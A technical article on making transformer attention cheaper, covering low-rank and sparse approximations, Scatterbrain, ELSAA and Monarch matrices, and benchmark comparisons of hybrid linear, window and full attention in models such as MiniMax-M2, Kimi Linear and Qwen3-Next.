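The new weights don't add up to 1, but the output is the same.

This is consistent with the example of a thousand lookups, in which a rank of 64 lost 93.6% of the retrieved values. That example used a matrix chosen without using the values, whereas AVV⁺ is built from them, so a rank of 128 loses nothing when the values have 128 components.

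For the same reason, the result doesn't help fixed methods. V changes with every text, so AVV⁺ does too. Its thin factors are U = AV and W = V⁺, so computing them requires already having the output AV. A low-rank method first computes the summary WV, which here is V⁺V. If the columns of V are independent, this is the identity matrix, which contains nothing from the text.

AVV⁺ also violates the causal mask, so a language model that writes one token at a time could not use it. In the example, the masked row for "Ana" is (1, 0, 0, 0), since the first token can attend only to itself. In AVV⁺ the row becomes (0.962, 0, 0, 0.192), which gives weight to "she", three tokens later.

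So low-rank matrices that lose nothing exist for every input, but a method that uses little compute may not be able to find them. Sui, Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention*, instead study what rank an approximation needs if it must work for every set of values of limited size. They measure error by adding up the absolute differences between the attention matrix and its approximation in each row and taking the largest total, the same row sum that Lee computed. If no value vector is longer than 1, a token's output can change by at most that total. A method that compresses the text without knowing the values has to meet something closer to this stricter standard.

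### Weight that doesn't matter

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, call AVV⁺ the effective attention and credit the idea to Brunner and colleagues. They split A into this part and a remainder whose product with V is zero. The remainder can be nonzero whenever a text has more tokens than each value vector has components.

They compared BERT's ordinary and effective attention matrices on five comprehension tasks with texts of up to 128 tokens. Ordinary attention puts large weights on a separator token that marks the end of a sentence. In effective attention, those weights mostly disappeared, and words such as nouns and verbs gained weight. Vertical stripes in a matrix mean that many tokens attend to the same few. On one task, the share of heads whose matrix consisted mainly of such stripes fell from 27.9% with ordinary attention to 11.5% with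 effective attention.

Matrix error can therefore understate or overstate the error in a head's output. In the mixed head, suppose the first token is a sink with value zero. The rank-1 approximation captures 85% of the energy, but it gives every token roughly 0.3 times the average of all values, when the output should be 0.3 times each token's own value. An approximation that got every weight on the first token wrong, but the other weights right, would have a large squared error and leave the output unchanged.

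### Choosing entries with and without the values

Gupta and Berant's *Value-aware Approximate Attention* (2021) applies Carathéodory's theorem to sparse attention. By this theorem, any weighted average of vectors with d components is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. With one component, for example, the average of 0, 4, 5 and 11 is 5, which is also a weighted average of just 0 and 11. The value vectors in BERT-like models have 64 components per head, so 65 nonzero entries in each row of the attention matrix are enough to reproduce the head's output exactly, however long the text is.

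Those entries need not be the ones with the largest weights. Gupta and Berant give the example of three values, (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3), with weights 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4, which produce the output (0.25, 0.7, 1.2). If an approximation may keep only one value, the first is closer to this output than the third, even though the first has the smallest weight and the third the largest. Their squared distances from the output are 2.49 and 3.79.

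To measure the difference, they trained a RoBERTa model to fill in hidden words in texts of 4,096 tokens. It got 24.2% of them wrong with full attention. They then replaced its attention without further training:

| Attention | Hidden words wrong (%) |
|---|---|
| Full | 24.2 |
| The 65 largest weights per row | 43.5 |
| The best 65 entries, given the values | 24.2 |
| Performer, 256 features | 89.8 |
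| Hashing, 4 rounds of 64 keys | 90.4 |
| Hashing, 16 rounds of 512 keys | 26.1 |

Keeping only the 65 largest weights in each row, or 1.6% of its entries, nearly doubled the error rate. RoBERTa's attention was therefore not sparse enough to be approximated with that many entries, even when the largest were chosen exactly. A model trained with this limit might still adapt to it.

The value-aware choice has the same drawback as AVV⁺, because finding the best 65 entries requires the true output. Gupta and Berant present it as an ideal, not as a working method. The value-aware choice also assumes that the model recalculates the weights on the chosen entries, since the original weights would give a different average.

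The gap was smaller in a six-layer language model on texts of 512 tokens, where keeping only the 65 largest weights raised perplexity from 30.5 to 33.5. The same restriction raised perplexity far more in two models trained with other functions in place of softmax's exponential. It rose from 35.3 to 62.7 with the function from Katharopoulos and colleagues' linear attention, and from 34.2 to 310.2 with a squared dot product. Both functions spread the weight over more tokens than softmax does, so the top 65 hold less of it. The sparsity of a trained model's attention therefore depends partly on which function it uses.

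## What happens to quality when layers use windows or linear attention

Testing premise 2 (the lost information matters to the answers) and premise 3 (depth, extra heads and training don't make up for it) requires comparing trained models that use windows or linear attention in some or all layers against full-attention models of similar size.

### Long Range Arena

The first widely used comparison was Long Range Arena, which Yi Tay and colleagues at Google released in 2020. Its inputs run from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. In one task the model reads a film review character by character and classifies it as positive or negative, and in another it reads an image pixel by pixel and decides whether a dashed line joins two dots. Tay's team trained small models from scratch on each task and ranked about ten efficient designs by average accuracy. Big Bird came first, slightly ahead of full attention,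 and a plain local window came last.

The ranking did not carry over to language. Wenhan Xiong and colleagues pretrained several of the designs on text, trained them on long-document tasks, and reported that none beat a simple local window (*Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*, 2021).

Long Range Arena also requires only one label per input, so a model can do well by accumulating evidence in a state of constant size. S4, a recurrent model from 2021 that works this way, scored far higher than the transformers. But a language model must also reproduce particular names and numbers from its prompt. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) compares models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, on six question-answering tasks. The first model below uses full attention. The others, including S4's descendant Mamba-2, keep only a state of constant size in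 every layer.

| Model | Fields from FDA documents | Fields from web pages | TriviaQA | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 65.7 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 45.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.3 | 34.0 | 62.3 | 34.7 |
| DeltaNet | 27.4 | 29.6 | 60.3 | 32.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 13.6 | 20.7 | 59.4 | 28.6 |

The models score similarly on TriviaQA, whose questions a model can often answer from what it learned in training, but their scores differ widely when the answer is a detail in the prompt. This supports premise 2 for models that use linear attention in every layer, and at this size training did not make up for the loss.

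### MiniMax's return to full attention

At the end of 2023, MiniMax committed its next main model to linear attention. The journalist Li Na (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* ("Why do Kimi and DeepSeek appear in the same model diagram?"), reports that a purely linear model with about 15 billion parameters performed almost as well as an ordinary transformer. Larger versions had trouble retrieving details from long texts, so MiniMax put some full attention back. After about 3,700 trial pretraining runs, it settled on one full-attention layer for every seven layers of Lightning Attention, an efficient implementation of linear attention.

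MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, follows this pattern. According to *MiniMax-01*, it has 456 billion parameters and can process up to 4 million tokens. M1, the company's next reasoning model, used the same mixture.

The hybrid looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks everyone used at the time. Haohai Sun, who led the pretraining of MiniMax's next model, M2, names MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly weaker at complex multi-hop reasoning, which requires chaining several facts together. MiniMax then devised new metrics for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. Sun was still concerned because nobody knew whether the new metrics would predict real performance in an even larger model, or which other weaknesses remained.

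M2, released in October 2025 with 230 billion parameters, uses full attention in every layer. Quality was one reason, and Sun adds that linear attention is more sensitive to low-precision numbers, which had already caused serious trouble in M1's reinforcement learning, and that the software for running models that use it was less mature.

### A failed conversion to sliding windows

MiniMax published no scores for the multi-hop deficit, but it published scores for a second attempt to save computation, which used sliding windows. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how the team switched part of the attention to windows and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The team varied the share of full attention, mixed the two kinds across and within layers, and added sink tokens. Every variant got worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from material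 in the prompt.

| Test after pretraining | Full attention | Window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several lookups, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several lookups, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| HELMET, learning from examples | 75.8 | 72.7 |
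| Translation from Kalamang | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translation into Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

In the common-words task, the model has to find the most frequent words in a long list, so the evidence is spread over the whole text. In the translation tests, it has to learn Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, from a grammar book in the prompt. The window hybrid's scores did not drop on exam questions, mathematics or RULER at 32,000 tokens, but they dropped sharply on the tests that draw on many distant passages.

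MiniMax found that, after fine-tuning, the window models did significantly worse on benchmarks with more than 32,000 tokens of context and only slightly differently on shorter ones. Full attention led on five of the seven agent benchmarks for which MiniMax published scores, including repairing software (54.7 to 50.2 on SWE-bench Verified) and a simulated telecom help desk (32.5 to 21.0). The window model led on a simulated shop's customer service (67.5 to 62.3) and a web-search test (63.0 to 58.0). On GAIA-103, a difference of 1.9 points is two questions out of 103. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, calls the result more nuanced than a simple win for full attention, which seems right. MiniMax did not break these scores down by length, so the best evidence for a threshold above 32,000 tokens is the RULER results.

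Sun attributes the failure to the many heads that learn to attend to the whole text early in pretraining and hardly change as pretraining continues. These include retrieval heads and induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever followed it. If a report introduces "Commissioner Adeyemi" on its first page, an induction head can supply the surname when "Commissioner" appears again 100,000 tokens later. With a window, the head can't attend to the first page. Sun says that engineers can look for such heads and leave them exact, but that finding them all is nearly impossible.

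The experiment therefore tests converting a model to windowed attention late in training. A long period of further training did not repair the converted model, but a model trained with windows from the start might organize its heads differently. The experiment also provides no evidence about linear attention, although Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, describes the failed conversion as one to Lightning Attention.

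Scholak replied to MiniMax that a program can choose which layers keep exact attention. Nvidia built Jet-Nemotron this way, choosing among about 30.5 billion ways to arrange 3 full-attention layers, 7 window layers and 26 linear ones in a 36-layer model. The 4-billion-parameter version beat Qwen3-1.7B on standard benchmarks, but it had more than twice as many parameters, and the 2-billion version was slightly behind. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the conversion preserved quality.

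### Why common tests miss the damage

Average next-token loss barely rises when an approximation removes links between distant tokens. Suppose one token in 1,000 is predictable only from distant text. Full attention gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and the approximation gives it 0.01. The loss on that token rises by ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.5, but the average over all tokens rises by only 0.0045, which increases perplexity by 0.45%. A slight improvement on the other 999 tokens would cancel this increase.

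Finding a single fact is a better test, but an easy one, because one head in one exact layer can do it. Questions with several steps, like the one about Mira's key, need several exact layers in the right order. Errors also compound, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a chain of five only 77% of the time. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with sparse attention, treats a needle test at 512,000 tokens as evidence of retrieval only, not of long-context understanding.

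RULER tests more than retrieval, but papers usually report an average over its 13 tasks. A drop from 90 to 72 on one task, like the one MiniMax measured, lowers that average by only 1.4 points.

Test length matters as much as the task. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) compares seven variants of one sparse-attention model that differ in their position encoding, budget or use of summaries. All seven scored between 94.3 and 96.0 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, but their scores ranged from 0 to 65.0 at a million tokens.

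Long agent tasks are probably the most demanding test. An agent's context fills up with commands, error messages, search results and its own reasoning, and a constraint from the first few steps may decide whether the last one is correct. Raschka notes that removing M2's earlier reasoning from the context lowered its scores, most of all in deep search and software engineering. Sun says the computation needed for a statistically significant result grows astronomically as tasks get harder, which is a problem for a company studying more efficient attention because computation is scarce.

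### Kimi Linear against full attention

Within a week of MiniMax's explanation, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the strongest evidence for the other side. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid and a full-attention model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Each had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. The full-attention model used multi-head latent attention, which compresses the stored keys and values but still scores every pair of tokens. The hybrid used the same attention in one layer out of four and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) in the other three.

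KDA is a form of linear attention that corrects its state instead of only adding to it. For each new key k, scaled to length 1, and value v, it updates the state H as follows:

H ← (I − βkkᵀ) D H + βkvᵀ

I is the identity matrix, β sets how strongly the new pair overwrites the old content, and D is a diagonal matrix that makes old content fade. Suppose a text gives a timeout as 10 and later changes it to 12, and both mentions have the same key. The linear attention of Katharopoulos and colleagues would return the average, 11. With β = 1 and no fading, KDA first removes the 10 and then returns 12. DeltaNet does the same, and Gated DeltaNet adds one fading rate per head. KDA has a separate rate for each row of the state, so a head can forget some things quickly and keep others. The state still has a constant size, so the limits on low-rank methods apply to these layers too.

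Yu Zhang and colleagues tested the models at 128,000 tokens. Their third hybrid, in the fourth column, keeps rotary position encoding (RoPE) in its full-attention layers. RoPE, the usual way to encode token positions, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so attention scores depend on the distance between tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid with RoPE | KDA hybrid |
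|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| MRCR (picking one of several similar passages) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| RepoQA (finding a function in a code repository) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| Frames (combining several articles) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| LongBench V2 (reasoning over long documents) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 54.5 |

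The hybrid did not beat full attention on two tests in the table above or on a test of writing commit messages for code, although the abstract claims it did so on every task. The two in the table, Frames and LongBench V2, both require reasoning across passages, where MiniMax's hybrid was weak. The differences of 1.7 and 1.1 points are too small to prove a weakness, but on these two tests the paper's hybrid doesn't repeat its clear gains in retrieval.

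The hybrid's overall lead also depended on removing RoPE from the full-attention layers, which left the KDA layers to track token order. With RoPE, the hybrid scored slightly lower on average than full attention. Yu Zhang and colleagues did not report a full-attention model with a similar change, so some of the lead could come from how the hybrid handles position rather than from linear attention.

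They chose the ratio of three to one by training smaller models on texts of 4,096 tokens:

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (all full attention) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

By this measure, a ratio of seven to one beats full attention. MiniMax used the same ratio and found its model weak at multi-hop reasoning. The results don't contradict each other, because the two companies used different kinds of linear attention and very different model sizes, but perplexity measured on short texts could not have revealed MiniMax's problem. The drop in perplexity from 5.77 to 5.65 lowers the average loss by 0.021, more than four times the increase in the example where a model lost one distant link per 1,000 tokens.

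KDA itself does seem better than its predecessor, Gated DeltaNet. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters raised scores by 2 to 6 points in mathematics and 2 to 4 points in information extraction. The finished model uses KDA and full attention in a ratio of three to one.

### Larger hybrids

Alibaba's Qwen models have used the three-to-one pattern since Qwen3-Next in 2025, with Gated DeltaNet as the linear part. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* reports that this 80-billion-parameter model beat Qwen3-30B-A3B on RULER at every length, and beat the much larger Qwen3-235B up to 256,000 tokens. Both older models use full attention. But Qwen3-Next also has a different feed-forward design and other changes meant to stabilize training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention.

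Its successor Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps the pattern. Three Gated DeltaNet layers compress the history into a fixed-size state, and the fourth layer retrieves precisely from the full context (LMSYS, 2026). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that the model leads its predecessor, Qwen3.5, on 8 of 14 pretraining benchmarks and trails it by at most 2.6 points on the others, with a third of the active parameters. Qwen3.5 was already a hybrid, so this comparison is weak evidence about full attention. The Qwen team also found that loss and accuracy on later tasks do not always move together, since enlarging a table of word sequences kept lowering the loss after accuracy had stopped improving.

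When Kimi Linear appeared, Scholak warned that M2 was about five times larger than Kimi Linear and that nobody knew whether the result would hold at that size. Moonshot AI has since trained Kimi K3, a hybrid 12 times the size of M2, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Raschka describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear (*Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). *Kimi K3* reports that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall at its release in July 2026 and beat the other models in the evaluation. A model that uses linear attention in most of its layers can therefore perform close to the best models.

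It is harder to say how much KDA contributed. Moonshot's previous model, with a trillion parameters, used softmax attention in every layer, but the two models also differ in data, training recipe and feed-forward layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) says that the evidence at a million tokens consists of benchmark scores and includes no measurements of what the attention layers do at that length.

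Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash goes further and has no full-attention layers. Li Na found 34 KDA layers and 11 sparse-attention layers in its configuration file, and Raschka gives the same count in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. The total matches the 45 text layers listed in *GLM 5.3 Flash*, SGLang's guide to running the model. Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes the model as stronger than GLM-5.2, which has more than twice as many parameters. Again, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because other things changed too.

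Nvidia's Nemotron-H models mix full attention with Mamba-2, and the 8-billion-parameter version has 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 full-attention layers. Wizwand's *long context*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists a model that appears to be the later Nemotron 3 Super, with RULER scores of 88.3 at 128,000 tokens, 82.5 at 512,000 and 71 at a million. Without a full-attention model for comparison, the scores don't show whether the decline comes from the approximate layers or from the difficulty of the longer texts.

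OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma use sliding windows instead. In gpt-oss, layers with a 128-token window alternate with full-attention layers. Gemma 3 has five layers with a 1,024-token window for each full-attention layer. Sun was surprised by the design of gpt-oss, which came out after MiniMax's own attempt, and recommends both families to anyone interested in how windows affect long contexts. Neither company released a full-attention version for comparison, so we know that windows are good enough to ship but not how much they reduce quality.

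| Model | Approximate layers for each exact or sparse one | Full-attention comparison | Long-context result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 7 (Lightning Attention) | Internal, scores unpublished | Weaker multi-hop reasoning |
| Kimi Linear | 3 (KDA) | Same size, data and recipe | 2.3 points higher on average |
| Qwen3-Next | 3 (Gated DeltaNet) | Older Qwen3 models | Higher on RULER up to 256,000 tokens |
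| Kimi K3 | 2.9 (KDA) | No model of the same size | Strong scores, cause unclear |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.1 (KDA) | No model of the same size | No controlled result |
| gpt-oss | 1 (window of 128) | None released | No controlled result |

Kimi Linear is the only model in the table with a published comparison against full attention that holds size, data and recipe constant.

### What the remaining exact layers contribute

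Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained small models of 376 million to 1 billion parameters to find out what each kind of layer does. They trained the models first on texts of 4,000 tokens and then on texts of 32,000. In the standard hybrids, one layer in four used full attention without position encoding. The other three used windows of 128 tokens, one of two kinds of linear attention, or full attention with RoPE.

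All these hybrids reached a lower loss on texts within the training length than a model with RoPE and full attention in every layer. Even the hybrid that used full attention in every layer and varied only the position encoding did so. So part of a hybrid's advantage can come from mixing layers with and without position encoding, as Kimi Linear does but its full-attention baseline does not.

Liu and colleagues then hid a fact in the text and checked whether it was among the 64 tokens a head weighted most heavily. Linear attention has no ordinary weights, so for those heads they measured how strongly each value affects the output. The full-attention heads without position encoding found the fact most often, but also spread their attention widely. Window heads almost never found it, as expected when it lies outside the window. The linear heads and the RoPE heads behaved alike, attending to fewer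 tokens and missing the fact more often.

The exact heads locate information roughly, and the model also needs the other heads. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the exact heads without position encoding, scores on RULER and on a test of tracking people and objects through a long text fell less than when they added it to the other heads. Three heads with RoPE for each head without it worked best in most cases, and a larger share without position encoding made the models worse on texts longer than those in training. The noise test used only 4,000 tokens, and the approximate layers' task is easier at that length than at 128,000.

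After training on texts of 4,000 tokens, the window hybrids coped better with longer texts than the linear hybrids did, but the linear hybrids were ahead after further training on texts of 32,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues traced this to the window hybrids, whose predictions improved a great deal near the start of a text during the further training but hardly at all far into it. The query and key matrices changed much more in the window layers than in the full-attention layers, but a layer with a 128-token window can't reach distant text however well it is trained.

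Widening the window to 2,048 tokens during the second stage helped, as did a loss function that gives more weight to tokens that depend on distant text. Together, these changes made the window hybrids competitive with Gated DeltaNet hybrids. This suggests a second possible reason for MiniMax's failed conversion, which also relied on continued pretraining. The two cases are not closely comparable, though, because M2 is more than 200 times larger and started from full attention.

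Premise 3 still looks true for models that use windows or linear attention in every layer, and it also held for the windows that MiniMax added late. It is much weaker for models trained from the start with one exact layer in every four. The exact layers may recover most of what the approximate layers lose, because they retrieve information from distant passages that the other layers can then process. Multi-hop reasoning over long texts remains the most likely exception.

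A three-to-one hybrid still computes a quarter of all scores, as many as a full-attention model computes on a text half as long. That is a reason to make the remaining exact layers sparse too, as in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax made a similar choice in June 2026, when it dropped full attention in M3 for a method that selects what each query attends to.

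## Factoring the attention matrix anew for each input

A model can also reduce the computation needed for attention by computing a compact factorization of the attention matrix for each input. Linear attention and Nyströmformer do this, but they approximate the whole matrix as one product of thin factors, which limits the links between tokens they can represent. Some richer designs add a sparse matrix to that product, and others use Monarch matrices, which consist of many small blocks of rank one. Premise 4 holds if these designs, or methods that select entries of the matrix, preserve the links that matter with an acceptable amount of computation.

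### Adding a sparse matrix to a low-rank one

*FMMformer* (Nguyen, Suliafu and colleagues, 2021) applies the fast multipole method from physics to attention. In a gravity simulation, this method computes the pull of nearby bodies one at a time and treats a distant galaxy as a single point. *FMMformer* computes softmax attention in a narrow band around the diagonal, computes linear attention over the whole text, and combines the two with learned weights. In 1,000 attention matrices from a small language model, removing a band around the diagonal generally lowered the rank, and removing a wider band lowered it further.

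Adding the band to linear attention worked better than using either alone. On Wikipedia text, the sum reached a perplexity of 36.11, compared with 38.40 for linear attention, 39.19 for the band and 34.29 for full attention. On five Long Range Arena tasks, its accuracy averaged 60.7%, compared with 58.7% for full attention. Long Range Arena is a poor guide to language modelling, though, and the sum and full attention again rank differently on the two tests.

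The band is in the same place in the matrix for every text, so the low-rank part alone must represent every link beyond it. This works for gravity, where a single distant star matters little, but a passkey 100,000 tokens back can matter more than any neighbouring token. In the multipole theory that Nguyen and colleagues adapt, "near" refers to the distance between a query and a key, whereas their band uses distance in the text.

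### Finding the large entries with hashing

In *Scatterbrain*, Chen, Dao and colleagues (2021) chose the sparse entries by comparing queries with keys. They judged accuracy against robust PCA, an older algorithm that splits a matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part. Finding the best split is computationally intractable in general, so it instead minimizes a weighted sum of the low-rank part's singular values and the sparse part's absolute entries. But robust PCA needs the full attention matrix as input and is far too slow to run at every training step.

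Scatterbrain replaces it with these steps:

1. Compute Performer's random features for all queries and keys. The product φ(q)·φ(k) estimates e^(q·k) for any pair.
2. Hash all queries and keys, using a function that tends to give similar vectors the same code. Pairs with the same code are likely to have large scores.
3. For each of those pairs, store the difference e^(q·k) − φ(q)·φ(k) in a sparse matrix.
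4. Multiply the low-rank and sparse parts by V separately, add the results, and divide by the row totals.

The subtraction in step 3 prevents double counting. In the example with "Ana", the exact exponentials in the row for "she" are 7.39, 1, 1 and 2.72. Suppose the random features estimate them as 6.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 2.5, and the hash pairs "she" with "Ana". Adding the exact value to the estimate would give 13.39 for "Ana", and a weight of 0.74 instead of the exact 0.61. Scatterbrain stores the difference, 7.39 − 6.0 = 1.39, so the sum is 7.39 and the weight is 0.62.

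Pairs that the hash misses keep Performer's estimate. For queries and keys of length 1, Chen and colleagues prove that the combined estimate is right on average and that its variance is 1 − p times Performer's, where p is the probability that the hash finds the pair. This helps most with sharp matches, which Performer estimates worst, but if the hash misses such a match, the error is as large as Performer's.

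### When each form is enough

Whether a sparse or a low-rank matrix fits the attention matrix better depends on how sharply the scores separate matches from other tokens. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens has a score of β with its own key and 0 with every other key. The table compares a sparse approximation that keeps only the 1,000 diagonal entries with the best matrix of rank 1. Errors are shares of the attention matrix's squared norm.

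| β | Weight on the matching token | Error, diagonal only | Error, rank 1 only | Error, sum of the two forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 3.5 | 3.2% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 0 |
| 7 | 52.3% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0 |

The sum is exact because a rank-1 matrix reproduces the even background and a diagonal matrix adds the extra weight on the matches. The two matrices together take about 3,000 numbers instead of a million.

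Chen and colleagues prove a general version. Their tokens form many small random clusters, in which the members are at a typical distance Δ from the centre. The factor β multiplies all scores and is the inverse of what researchers call the softmax temperature. As n grows, the theorem distinguishes three ranges:

- **High temperature** (β far below ln n / ln d). A low-rank matrix is enough, and its rank grows more slowly than any power of n. A sparse matrix fails unless it keeps a constant share of all n² entries.
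- **Medium temperature** (β from (1 − Δ²) ln n up to a constant times ln n). A sum of the two forms needs barely more than n numbers. A low-rank matrix fails unless its rank is close to n, and a sparse one fails unless it keeps a constant share of all entries.
- **Low temperature** (β at least a constant times ln n). A sparse matrix with a number of entries proportional to n is enough, and a low-rank one fails unless its rank is close to n.

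The theorem doesn't give the constants that separate the last two ranges. It also assumes that each token's query and key are the same vector, and it covers the exponentials before softmax divides each row by its total. Real heads don't meet these assumptions, but the pattern also appeared in a small trained transformer. Chen and colleagues found that sparse approximations did best on its sharpest attention matrices and low-rank ones on its most diffuse. For matrices between these extremes, robust PCA cut the error by up to 95%.

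### Scatterbrain's results

For the first two rows of the table, Chen and colleagues replaced the attention in a trained image classifier, T2T-ViT, without further training. For the other rows, they trained small models from scratch and limited each approximation to an eighth of the full computation.

| Test | Full attention | Hashing alone | Random features alone | Scatterbrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
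| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 81.7 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| Matrix error on ImageNet (%) | – | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 25.26 | 27.68 | 66 | 26.72 |
| Copying a string (perplexity) | 1 | 6.8 | 49 | 2.58 |
| Long Range Arena, average (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 59.4 |

Adding hashing to random features without the correction gave an accuracy of 79.7% and a matrix error of 12.6%, worse than either method alone. With the correction, the error was within about 20% of robust PCA's, and the program ran 100,000 times faster.

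The Scatterbrain abstract reports a perplexity up to 4 points better than that of sparse or low-rank methods, but that figure comes from the copying task. On Wikipedia text, Scatterbrain was 1 point better than hashing alone and 1.5 points worse than full attention.

Chen and colleagues also report that hashing alone usually had the largest matrix error on language modelling. They say this matches the trained models' results, but in their table random features alone did far worse than hashing alone, with a perplexity of 66. As with LoLA's cache, closeness to the softmax matrix was a poor guide to how well a language model worked.

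### ELSAA

Heidari, Rahimi and Moon (2026), in *ELSAA*, keep the sum but combine the parts differently. Their sparse part sorts queries and keys by hash code, cuts the sorted list into equal blocks, and computes exact attention within each block. Their low-rank part, RACE, spreads each key and value over a set of hash buckets and keeps bucket totals that all queries can use. Each part divides by its own row total, so each returns a complete weighted average.

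A complete average from a few keys can count for too much. Suppose the exponentials in a query's block add up to 20, while RACE estimates a total of 1,000 for the whole row. The block holds about 2% of the row's weight, but its average would enter the sum at full strength. ELSAA multiplies it by

m = s / (s + λr)

where s and r are the two row totals and λ is a positive number that the model can learn. With λ = 1, m is 0.02 in this case. If the block's total were also 1,000, m would be 0.5. Learned gates then scale both parts for each token. Unlike Scatterbrain, ELSAA doesn't subtract the selected pairs from the low-rank part, so some double counting can remain.

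Heidari and colleagues trained classifiers on long inputs. They also trained models to retrieve a hidden value from texts of 1,024 tokens, then tested them on longer texts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse part alone | RACE alone | Sum without m | ELSAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a scientific paper, 32,000 tokens | 70.1 | 84.9 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
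| Three image tasks, 16,000 tokens, average | 34.3 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 29.4 | 31.1 |
| Whether two papers share a subject, 64,000 tokens | about 50 | – | 66.3 | 66.0 | 65.3 |
| Hidden value, 16,384 tokens | 100 | 100 | 6.4 | – | 100 |
| Hidden value, 65,536 tokens | out of memory | 100 | 2.2 | – | 84.2 |

The factor m raised the average of the first four tasks by 1.3 points but lowered the score on pairs of papers by 0.7. Full attention did best on the images. Its poor results on the papers look like a training failure, because it classified only 82% of its training examples correctly in the 32,000-token test, and full-attention language models such as MiniMax-M2 handle much longer texts. FlashAttention also ran out of memory at 32,768 tokens, which is odd because its extra memory grows only linearly with n, so the set-up may be the cause.

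On the hidden-value test, the low-rank part helped at 512 tokens, where ELSAA scored 100% and the sparse part alone scored 24.6%. At 65,536 tokens the low-rank part lowered the score, and hashing alone scored 100%. RACE alone failed on long texts, as expected, because its summary has a constant size and the test requires one exact value.

Heidari and colleagues also prove that the sum can exceed the cap on rank. If the low-rank part has rank r, the sum generally has rank min(n, ν + r), where ν is the largest number of selected entries with no two in the same row or column. In the example of a thousand lookups, a hash that found 900 of the pairs, combined with a rank-64 part, would give a rank of 964. But the formula gives the same rank if the hash picks 900 wrong pairs, so a high rank doesn't guarantee correct retrieval.

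### Monarch matrices

Tri Dao and colleagues introduced Monarch matrices in 2022 as a cheap form for a network's learned weights. For attention, a program cuts the text into m blocks of b tokens, so that n = m × b. The weight from the query at position j of block l to the key at position i of block k is

L(j, k, l) × R(k, j, i)

L is the share of the query's attention that goes to block k, and R divides that share among the block's tokens. R doesn't depend on l, the query's block, so queries at the same position in different blocks must divide their attention within any one key block in the same proportions.

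With 16,384 tokens in 128 blocks of 128, L and R each hold 128³ numbers, for a total of about 4.2 million, or 1/64 of the 268 million entries in the attention matrix. They can represent the identity matrix exactly, because L maps each query to its own block and R maps it to its own position within the block. A low-rank product with the same number of entries has rank 128, and its squared error in approximating the identity is at least 99.2% of the identity's squared norm.

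The restriction shows up with four tokens in two blocks, (1, 2) and (3, 4). Queries 1 and 3 are both first in their blocks. Suppose query 1 needs key 1 and query 3 needs key 2:

```
          key 1   key 2
query 1     1       0
query 3     0       1
```

This slice of the matrix must have rank one, because both queries have to use the same proportions within the first block, but the table has rank two. The best Monarch approximation gives both queries (½, ½), so each receives the average of two values.

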